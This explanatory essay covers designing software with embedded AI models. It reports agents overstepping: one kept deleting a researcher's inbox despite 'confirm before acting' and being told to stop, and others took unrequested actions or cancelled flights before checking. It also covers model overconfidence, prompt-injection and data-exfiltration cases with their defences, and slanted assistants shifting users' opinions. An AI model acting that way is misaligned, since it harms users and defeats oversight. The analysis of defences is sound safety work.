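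OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released it to all Atlas users. Outside researchers had also manipulated Atlas with a few words in a Google Doc, according to Fortune (2025). Brave, which makes a competing browser, had found a flaw in Perplexity's Comet and warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable.

### Can anyone solve it?

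David C thinks it "very possible" that developers will never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the computer security term "confused deputy", which means a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. He advises developers to limit the damage such a trick can do, and says the task may not suit a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

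He is especially worried about embedding AI in other software. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to make defaults safer. Companies are now putting generative AI into most applications, and he fears a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection from the start.

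Two weeks later, OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. It was more hopeful about reducing the risk, and expected that finding attacks early and retraining its models would make attacks harder and more expensive. The Decoder objected that the comparison shifts responsibility to users. People can learn to spot scams, but only OpenAI can repair its agent. The objection is fair, but the comparison does suggest a useful safeguard. Many companies require a second signature on large payments because they know employees sometimes fall for scams.

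The May 2026 guidance from the Australian agency and its partners is stricter than either. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Read literally, this would rule out agents in most business inboxes, which contain contracts and payroll records. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still listed prompt injection among the risks of agents but encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI.

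These statements concern whether the model can reliably tell an instruction from data, and they don't imply that every program with a model must be unsafe. A summariser that has no way to send anything out can't leak the owner's mail, even if instructions in an email determine every word of its summary. For that reason, David C wants developers to rely mainly on ordinary code that limits what the model can do.

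### Fewer permissions

The simplest defence is to give the model fewer tools. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the program work out which tools a task requires and block the model from using any others. If the owner of an inbox wants a summary of it, the program gives the model a tool for reading mail but not one for sending it.

Restricting an agent's privileges can work well in tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites results in which Progent, a system that does this, cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another. But even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once. Real attackers can also study a defence and adapt to it.

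The drawback appears when the owner reads the summary and types "tell Costa that's fine". The assistant can't send the reply until the program gives it another tool, and by then it has already read the strangers' emails.

David C favours a stricter rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A model reading Costa's email could then do only what Costa could do, such as propose a meeting. It couldn't check the owner's accounts to see what Costa owes, though the owner would want it to do that before replying.

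OpenAI's advice to browse while logged out whenever the task allows it involves a similar sacrifice. A logged-out agent can compare printer prices, but it can't collect the owner's invoices from a supplier's customer portal.

### Separating reading from acting

Another design splits the work so that the part that reads outside text can't choose what happens next. Suppose the owner types "put Costa's new payment date in my calendar". A simple version has three steps:

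1. A planning model sees only the owner's sentence and writes a plan: find Costa's latest email, get the payment date, create a calendar entry.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and may return only a date.
3. Ordinary code checks that the answer is a date and carries out the rest of the plan.

A malicious email can still supply a false date, but it can't add a step that forwards the bank statement. This protection depends on the second model returning only a narrow result, such as a date. If it returned a free-text summary to a model that can act, the summary could contain an instruction from the email.

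CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this approach further. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) explains that CaMeL derives the permitted flow of steps and data from the user's trusted request, then uses that flow to restrict what outside text can influence. A related system, FIDES, labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. Code could use these labels to block sending a confidential bank statement to an address that came from a stranger's email.

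The design suits tasks whose steps are clear in advance, but it works poorly for requests like "read Ana's email and do what she needs", because nobody can write the plan before reading the email. Much of the appeal of agents comes from tasks like that. The Dot that helped with Casey Newton's insurance form had to look things up as it went, and what it found could affect what it needed next.

Anything the model writes after reading an untrusted email may have to be labelled untrusted too, so a cautious program soon blocks harmless actions as well. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* mentions work on more permissive tracking that reduces this problem. It also raises the question of where the rules come from, since somebody has to write them before these systems can enforce them. A bank has staff to do that, but the owner will probably have to accept the supplier's general rules, which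 can't take account of which customers the owner trusts.

### Confirming what leaves

Programs can also ask the user before they send anything. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email, and tells users to check what information they would be sharing. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should fill in the recipient and full content of the message in the confirmation request, because a model that is following a stranger's instructions might describe the email as a routine reply.

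Every confirmation takes time, and people stop reading prompts that appear too often. A program could ask only when private data is about to go to a new address. If the owner sends 40 messages a day and two go to new addresses, the program would ask at most twice a day instead of 40 times. But under this rule it would have sent the resignation letter without asking, since most people have written to their boss before.

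Confirmation also protects only the channels that the designers thought of. In the ReLeak cases, data left when Microsoft's own services fetched an image or processed a file, and neither would look to a user like sending a message. Code therefore has to control every outgoing connection, including those that involve no Send button. Refusing to load images from unknown sites has little downside beyond making some answers look plainer. Cutting the model's code off from the internet is more limiting, because that code can no longer fetch information such as today's exchange rate. Microsoft had already accepted that limit for Copilot, and the researchers still found a way around the block.

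## When the software should act, ask or do nothing

Confirmation requests interrupt the user, but software that acts without asking may send an email the user didn't want to send. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed combining agents with direct manipulation and turned the choice between asking and acting into a calculation. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step.

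### LookOut

Horvitz tried out his ideas in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups from examples, in this case about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't.

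Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar with an appointment already filled in for the user to correct. If it couldn't work out the day, it showed the most likely week instead of guessing a day. It gave people time to read a message before offering help, and waited longer when the message was long. Users could also start it by clicking an icon. Unanswered questions disappeared after a while.

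According to Mutlu's course slides, *AI as Design Material*, LookOut never became a product, but the pattern is now common. Google Maps reroutes drivers around a closed road without asking, asks before switching to a slightly faster route, and otherwise just shows the traffic.

### Horvitz's rule

Suppose Costa emails to ask for a copy of an invoice, and the owner's assistant has drafted a reply with the invoice attached. Let A stand for sending the reply, G for the owner wanting it sent, and ¬ for "not". Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the owner. The figures here are invented:

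| | The owner wants it sent | The owner doesn't want it sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant sends it | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0 |
| The assistant does nothing | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 1 |

Doing nothing when the owner wants the reply sent still scores 0.4, because the owner can send it by hand. If p is the probability that the owner wants it sent, the expected utilities are:

`sending: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)`

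`doing nothing: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)`

The assistant should choose whichever is higher. The two are equal when

`p × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]`

The left side is the expected gain from sending a wanted reply, and the right side is the expected loss from sending an unwanted one. Solving for p gives the threshold above which the assistant should act:

`p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])`

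With the figures in the table, p* is 1 / (1 + 0.6), or 0.625. If the program holds every message for a minute and shows an Undo button, the owner will stop most unwanted replies, which raises u(A,¬G) from 0 to 0.7. The threshold then falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.33, so the assistant can act on much weaker evidence.

The assistant can also ask. Say that asking is worth 0.9 whether or not the owner wants the reply sent, because the right thing happens either way but the question takes a moment to answer. The best choice then depends on p as follows:

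| | Do nothing | Ask | Send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without undo | Below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
| With undo | Below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.67 | Above 0.67 |

Asking is the best option over most of the range because the question is only a small interruption in this example. If it interrupted something important and asking were worth only 0.6, the assistant should never ask, because the better of acting and doing nothing is always worth at least 0.625.

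Horvitz expected the utilities to change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. The threshold falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. LookOut got its estimate from a classifier built for one question, but a developer who embeds a language model might instead ask the model how sure it is. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. When the models reviewed finished work by an agent built on the same model, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success on average, but the true rate was 22%. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% when the true rate was 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%.

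These figures measure only whether the work succeeded. An assistant that acts alone also needs to be right about whether the user wants the work done. In the example with undo, an assistant that trusted a stated 77% chance of success would send the reply, while one that knew the true figure was 22% would ask. Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that newer models may judge themselves better on average.

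A supplier with records of past results can correct the model's average confidence. If replies that the model rates at 90% are right only 60% of the time, the program can use 60%. This correction worked very well for GPT-5.2 Codex in Kaddour and colleagues' data, but it didn't help tell successes from failures. If good and bad replies get nearly the same score, the rule will make nearly the same choice every time, much as a fixed setting would. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs did help a little with Gemini and Claude, though it roughly doubled the cost of a review.

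Models also ask too few clarifying questions unless told to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, such as GPT-4.1, on questions with more than one reasonable meaning. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, they requested clarification at most about 5% of the time, and less often when they also had relevant passages to read. That is a bad sign for embedded models, which nearly always have something to read. But the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so a model that asked whenever it saw an ambiguity would ask many unnecessary questions.

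Horvitz's three options leave out a fourth, which is to look something up first. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some cancelled first, found no suitable seat and reported that they couldn't rebook. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one version and stop or ask on the other, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best of 17 models got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

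*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a stricter standard than Horvitz's, under which an agent must look or ask however small the chance of a collision. Requiring the agent to look seems right in most cases, since checking for a free seat delays the user by a second or two. But an agent that asked the user about every possible collision would bring back the constant interruptions that Horvitz was trying to avoid.

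The rule also doesn't specify whose utilities to use. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. In most current products the supplier chooses the values, usually without publishing them. A supplier that treats an unwanted message as a nuisance worth 0.7 will let the software send at 67% confidence, while an owner who could lose a customer over it would want 90%. The supplier may also have its own reasons for wanting the software to act. Meta, for example, plans to take a cut of what people buy through Muse.

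### The autonomy slider

In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, suggested that users should choose how much the model does. He calls this an "autonomy slider", and his main example is the programming tool Cursor. Its user can accept a suggestion with Tab, have the model change a selected passage or a whole file, or let it work on the entire project. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) lists similar levels in the search tool Perplexity, from a quick search to "deep research".

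Horvitz's thresholds control how sure the software must be before it acts, whereas this slider mostly controls how much it may change at once. A limit on the size of a change is easier for users to understand and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But the size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Reformatting 5,000 rows can be harmless, while a one-line email can lose a customer. The owner might therefore want separate settings for reading, editing, sending and paying.

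Karpathy's other advice was to make checking fast. In his account, the model generates and the person verifies, so a model that instantly writes 1,000 lines of code saves little time if someone has to read them all. He prefers small changes, with removed text in red, added text in green, and a single keystroke to accept or reject each one. He argues that people take in a picture with much less effort than a paragraph.

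He bases all this on his own experience and cites no trial. It fits the break-even rule, because when checking takes less effort, a request is worth making for smaller jobs. He also asked what a red-and-green comparison would look like in Photoshop, but didn't answer. A calendar could show the old and new times side by side. Nobody seems to have a good way yet to show the changes in a 40-page report that the model has reorganised.

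### Previews

A preview works only if it shows what an action will change before the action happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval request gave them too little information, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to their files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

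People seem to engage with a preview of a whole plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Part of the gap must be because a plan contains more to disagree with. But a plan also describes the work in terms the user cares about, and the user sees it before the agent has done any of the work.

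### Confirmation and approval fatigue

The program has to enforce confirmation in ordinary code. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Even an enforced confirmation fails if people approve everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

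Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product. But these caveats don't easily explain the decline within sessions, which matches the lapses of attention that people have with other reliable machines.

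This result narrows the range of probabilities in which Horvitz's rule favors asking. Asking about an unwanted reply is worth 0.9 only if the owner says no. If the owner catches half of the unwanted replies and approves the rest, asking about one is worth 0.45 on average. Without undo, asking is then the best choice only when p is between 0.52 and 0.82. If the owner catches 13.6%, as the testers did, asking is never the best choice, and the program should either send the reply or do nothing.

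People's own reports are a little more encouraging. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People tend to overrate their own care, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

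Code review shows a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of agent-written code approved more of it over time while commenting 28% less. The paper acknowledges that some of this change may reflect earned trust.

Yan tested 113 people who don't work in software, which is closer to the owner's situation. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

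That is far better than Anthropic's testers did, probably because the day was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Approval also wasn't always a mistake. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many would welcome.

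Another group in the same study could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that reached them. This group blocked fewer such actions than the people who reviewed every action individually. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, though the study can't establish that.

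One alternative is to have a second model check each action. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one of the company's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

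Another approach is to ask less often but at better moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, point out that Horvitz's rule covers single decisions, while an agent may take 30 steps that build on each other. Suppose the owner asks for November's invoices from 20 suppliers and the agent selects October. Asking after the first supplier prevents 19 wrong downloads, but asking after every supplier is tedious. Their method picks the checking points that minimise the total expected time, including time spent redoing work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The best spacing depends on how often the agent errs, so a more reliable agent should ask less often.

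### Undo

Undo protects people who didn't read the request, so it is more valuable the less they read. It is also harder to provide than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

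An email fails the third condition once Costa has received it. The Undo button in the earlier example works only because the program hasn't sent the message yet. Delaying the action works well for email, where a minute rarely matters, but poorly for buying the last seat on a flight.

Undoing an agent's edit to a shared file can erase someone else's later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and then another person changed it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both changes. A merge kept the other person's work if the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and stopped for a human decision if they overlapped. A program that offers to undo last week's changes to the owner's price list should therefore first check whether anyone has edited it since.

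The two researchers also sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how reversible their effects are. They placed 203 above the lowest, read-only level, and 115 of those in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, only about half the ratings matched. The general picture is still plausible because many useful tools send something to someone.

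Asking only about actions that the user can't reverse may not reduce interruptions much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted the approvals that different rules would have required. Their reversibility rule required 1,904, while a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes required 1,895. To interrupt people less, developers will probably have to make more actions reversible, for example by having the agent save a draft instead of sending it.

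Progress on making agents' actions reversible has been slow. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability, and even rarer for effects such as payments and deletions. Well-known benchmarks check whether an agent's action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and reverse a wrong one.

### Activity logs and graceful failure

An undo button helps only if the user knows what to undo, so the program needs a log of the actions taken. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.0% of practitioners said they check an agent's logs or its record of steps and reasoning, and 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. The code that carries out the actions should write the log, because a model's own account may be wrong.

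Most people, unlike programmers, aren't used to reading logs. The eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study tended to go through an agent's history from the beginning until they found the mistake, which is slow in a long task. A summary such as "Moved 12 invoices to Accountant, 3 skipped", with a link to the three, would be more useful to the owner than a list of tool calls. *Always-On Agents* adds that the log must link each action to the information it was based on. If the assistant stored a wrong address for Costa in March, the owner needs to find every message sent there.

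Graceful failure means that the rest of the program keeps working when the model doesn't. LookOut was an early example. When it couldn't identify a user's appointment, it showed the week view, which still put the user near the right place in the calendar. After Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. The flight agents didn't fail gracefully, because the original booking was already gone by the time they reported failure.

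Little direct evidence supports graceful failure. The six users who rated Oelen and Auer's guidelines put two rules about it among the three most important: a failing model must not break the interface, and users must be able to recover from errors.

### The 22 guidelines in practice

Oelen and Auer developed their 22 guidelines from Nielsen's ten general rules for usable interfaces and applied them to the Open Research Knowledge Graph, a public database in which volunteers and paid curators manually describe the contents of scholarly articles. The model's suggestions appear as "Smart Suggestions", such as a list of research problems that a paper might address.

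| Group | Guidelines | What they require | In the database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 5 | Mark suggestions clearly and admit they may be wrong | A light bulb icon and a distinctive blue |
| Control | 3 | Let users open, hide and switch off the help | The model runs only on demand |
| Usability | 5 | Fit into existing screens and stay optional and editable | Existing ways of working stay the same |
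| Error management | 3 | Keep the interface working and prevent errors | Fixed prompts, filled in with details such as a paper's title and abstract |
| Feedback and statistics | 3 | Make it easy to report bad suggestions | A feedback form for each kind of suggestion |
| Performance | 3 | Answer in seconds, limit requests and prevent misuse | A separate service writes the prompts |

Oelen and Auer planned to have the model judge whether a label followed certain rules, such as being short and reusable. They dropped the feature because identical prompts produced opposite verdicts, even at temperature 0, and percentage scores were no more reliable. Instead, they had the model write advice, which can vary without contradicting itself. They were using GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a current model would probably do better, but the choice was sound because curators will stop trusting a check that passes a label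 one minute and fails it the next.

The six curators rated the suggestions higher for usefulness than for correctness, presumably because a wrong suggestion can still give someone an idea. But they judged screenshots and didn't use the feature in their work, so the study can't show whether they would have let wrong suggestions into the database.

In Horvitz's terms, the guidelines require the software to do nothing until the user clicks. That suits a scholarly database, where nobody is in a hurry and a wrong entry can mislead researchers for years, but it suits the owner's inbox less well. If Ana proposes a new time at the end of a long email and the owner stops reading halfway, an assistant that waits for a click won't help, whereas LookOut might have asked.

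## Who decides: suppliers, defaults and off switches

LookOut's users could set the confidence threshold at which it offered help. Most people who use an embedded model have less control, because the supplier decides whether to include the model, whether to turn it on by default and whether users can turn it off. Microsoft's handling of Copilot in Windows 11 is the best documented example.

### Copilot in Windows 11

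In 2024 Microsoft announced Copilot features for notifications, the Settings app and File Explorer, the Windows file browser. It later shelved them, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft quietly scraps plans to bring Copilot to notifications and Settings*. Settings and File Explorer gained AI features anyway, but mostly without the Copilot name.

Meanwhile, Copilot buttons spread through other built-in programs. Windows Central complains in *You won* that Microsoft put them wherever it could. In September 2025, *Unlocking the potential of your files with a Microsoft 365 subscription* (Socha, 2025) announced Copilot commands in File Explorer for files stored in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. The next month, Microsoft began testing "Ask Copilot", a replacement for the taskbar's search box. It was off by default, according to Windows Latest's *Ask Copilot in the taskbar in place of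 Windows Search* (2025). But a feature that summarises files when people share them was on by default for Copilot customers, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

That November, Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote that the operating system was "evolving into an agentic OS", meaning one built around agents. ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* reports that many users objected and asked for speed and reliability instead. On March 20, 2026, in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality*, Davuluri promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad.

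He didn't promise to reduce AI itself, and the results varied. Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026) reports that the company removed the "Ask Copilot" button from Snipping Tool and Photos. In Notepad, it replaced the Copilot icon with a "Writing Tools" label, but Engadget's *Microsoft starts removing unnecessary Copilot buttons in Windows 11* notes that the tools behind it stayed almost the same. In August, Microsoft withdrew the taskbar box from testing. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature to "incorporate feedback"* reports that the company called the withdrawal temporary and didn't explain which feedback it meant.

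In September, Microsoft's Mark Linton spoke at IFA, a trade fair in Berlin. TechFinitive's *What we learned about Windows 11 K2 at IFA 2026* reports that future versions of Windows will weave "AI into not only the user experience but also the platform". Linton wanted everyday models to run on the PC, and he wanted companies to be able to restrict agents and log their actions. Windows Latest's *Copilot buttons in Windows 11* (2026) points out that local models would also cut Microsoft's costs.

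In October, Microsoft announced that it would remove eight Copilot commands from File Explorer's right-click menu between mid-November and December. *Microsoft recula con la IA en Windows 11 y retira 8 funciones* (Miranda, 2026) lists the commands, which include summarising a document, comparing files and extracting text. They remain available in OneDrive's activity centre.

A single "Ask Copilot" command replaces them in File Explorer. According to Topedia Blog's *"Ask Copilot" replaces Copilot actions in Windows File Explorer* (2026), the old commands worked only for customers with a Copilot Premium licence, and only on files synced to OneDrive. The new command also works for Basic users and on files outside OneDrive. If a file isn't synced, Copilot uploads a copy to OneDrive and displays a notice. So the change that Miranda's headline calls a retreat also gives more people access to Copilot,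 for more of their files.

In November, Microsoft confirmed that Copilot would return to the taskbar as part of a redesigned search box. Like the earlier box, it will stay off until the user turns it on. IT之家's *微软仍计划年底前为Win11任务栏搜索集成Copilot，采用自愿开启模式* (2026) reported on December 3 that Microsoft still planned to add it by the end of the year. TechRadar's *Microsoft plans two big interface changes for Windows 11* notes that some users remain cynical about the company's motives.

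The number of Copilot buttons is therefore a poor measure of how much AI Windows contains. Snipping Tool and Photos lost a feature, but Notepad mainly lost a label. "Writing Tools" describes the feature better than a brand name does, and one command clutters a menu less than eight do. But people could see from a label such as "Extract text" what they could do with a file, whereas the new command opens a chat with a suggested prompt for them to adapt. Removing a label can also make a feature harder to turn off. Engadget reports that Microsoft removed mentions of AI from Notepad's settings and put the off switch under "Advanced features", where someone looking for "AI" or "Copilot" could easily miss it.

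### What an off switch turns off

Other suppliers' switches differ greatly. The table describes them as they stood in 2025 and early 2026, but suppliers often move or rename settings.

| Feature | On by default? | Where the setting is | What still runs when it's off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Yes, on supported phones since iOS 18.3 | Settings, under "Apple Intelligence & Siri" | Basic Siri, and keyboard predictions from a small language model with its own switch |
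| Gmail's smart features | Yes in the US, but no in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan | Gmail's general settings | Spam filtering |
| Google's AI Overviews | Yes | No permanent switch, only a "Web" filter that the user can choose after a search | Overviews return with the next search |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Yes | No switch | The assistant stays in the app even if the user deletes the chat with it |
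| Firefox's AI features | Available by default, though some need setting up | Settings, under "AI Controls" | Any AI on the websites the user visits |

Gmail's switch covers too much, because it also controls older features such as sorting mail into tabs for promotions and social updates. The business owner may have to give up the tabs to stop a model from drafting replies. Some people will leave the setting on for the tabs, so Google can't treat that as evidence that they like the drafts.

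In April 2025 the BBC reported that WhatsApp called Meta AI "entirely optional", although users couldn't remove it. The assistant is optional in the sense that nobody has to talk to it. A separate privacy setting lets people block the use of a particular chat's messages for AI features, but it doesn't remove the Meta AI button.

Firefox offers the clearest choice. In February 2026 its maker, Mozilla, added a single switch that blocks the browser's current generative AI features and any it adds later. Blocking future features is particularly useful because users would otherwise have to check the settings after every update. Users can also keep one feature, such as translation, and block the rest. But the switch can't stop Google from showing an AI Overview on a page that Firefox displays.

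So "off" may mean that a button disappears, that a feature stops offering help, or that the model no longer reads the user's text. The last matters most to an owner with confidential mail, and it is usually the hardest to confirm from a settings page.

### What people want

Complaints on Windows news sites come mostly from people who care enough about Windows to read about it. Representative surveys show calmer attitudes. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

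These answers are reasonably consistent, since someone can welcome help with a letter and still want to decide when a model reads their mail. But the survey was about AI in general, and someone worried about jobs or faked videos may not object to a summary button.

In another Pew survey, in August 2025, 20% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results found them extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful and 28% not too useful or not useful at all. Most apparently found some use in a feature they hadn't asked for, but the most common answer was only "somewhat useful", which is weak evidence that people want such a feature in every program. Neither survey covered whether these features should be on by default, which is what suppliers most need to know.

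### The case for switching features on

Suppliers have a reasonable argument for turning features on by default. Most people never explore their settings, so a useful feature that starts switched off will reach few of the people it could help. Novices may gain the most from such features and are the least likely to look for them. People would not want to search through menus to turn on a spam filter, for example. Asking everyone during setup would add a step, and Davuluri's March post promised a setup with fewer pages.

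The usability researcher Jared Spool collected people's settings files for Microsoft Word and found that fewer than 5% had changed any settings. Automatic saving was off by default in that version. People told him they assumed Microsoft had a good reason, but he learned that a programmer had simply filled the settings file with zeros, which left automatic saving off.

Windows runs on 1.6 billion devices a month, according to Windows Latest. If users changed the default setting for a Copilot feature on 5% of those devices, whether the default was on or off, the feature would run on 1.52 billion devices if it were on by default and 80 million if it were off. The supplier's choice of default would make a difference of 1.44 billion devices.

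The suppliers' argument is weaker than it seems because the inertia that keeps people from finding a good feature also keeps them from turning off a bad one. High use of a default feature is therefore weak evidence that people want it. A supplier could find out what people want by asking a random sample of new users to choose, with neither option preselected, and then make the majority's choice the default. But the default should also depend on how much it would harm the minority. If 70% of people want a summary button, the other 30% can ignore it, but a minority of the same size would have a more serious complaint about a model that reads all their incoming mail by default.

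Suppliers also have commercial reasons to turn features on by default. Doing so raises the usage figures they show investors and can help justify a higher subscription price.

### The influence of whoever supplies the model

Even users who want the model have little say over what it tends to write. The supplier's training determines which words, arguments and products the model is likely to suggest. The program's maker adds standing instructions and chooses which services the model can use. A mail company that rents its model controls the instructions but not the training, and the user usually controls neither.

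A small change can affect every user at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. People noticed within hours because the replies were public and off topic. A slight bias in the replies an email program drafts would be much harder to spot, because each user sees only their own drafts.

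Chaudhary and Penn, who quoted Huang's forecast that a model will sit in front of nearly everything, think this position gives suppliers a new kind of power. Models can cheaply produce text in any style and emotional tone, so whoever controls them can flood public discussion or make it more uniform. During a conversation, a model can also adapt the order, wording and tone of someone's options to that person. Chaudhary and Penn add that companies could test such tactics on simulated people before using them on real ones.

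They argue that the technology makes this kind of steering possible, but much of their argument is extrapolated from laboratory research, and they don't show that any supplier of office software does it. Ordinary commercial steering can be simpler. If the owner asks an assistant to find accounting software, the supplier can earn more by having it mention a partner's product first. Search engine companies have the same incentive, but their results pages show several alternatives, whereas an assistant may name only one.

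### Can suggestions change opinions?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good for society as people who wrote alone. Their answers to a survey afterwards also moved towards the assistant's side.

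People accepting suggestions to save typing could explain the change in the posts, but not the change in their survey answers, which they gave without help. Perhaps they came to believe what they had just written.

Later experiments with 2,582 people, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, found similar shifts on political questions such as the death penalty. Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. This suggests that a supplier's general notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't prevent it either.

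In both studies, the researchers slanted the assistant on purpose and measured opinions soon afterwards. A commercial assistant would probably have a weaker slant, and the effect may fade within days. But people in an experiment write one post, while someone with an embedded model may see suggestions every working day. The long-term effect could be smaller or larger than in these experiments, and nobody seems to have measured it.

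### Does writing become more alike?

Suggestions can also influence people without anyone intending it. In a 2025 study, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans' in style and content. The model tended to suggest pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. Indian participants accepted 25% of suggestions and Americans 19%, but the Indian participants' writing sped up less because they more often had to correct the suggestions they accepted.

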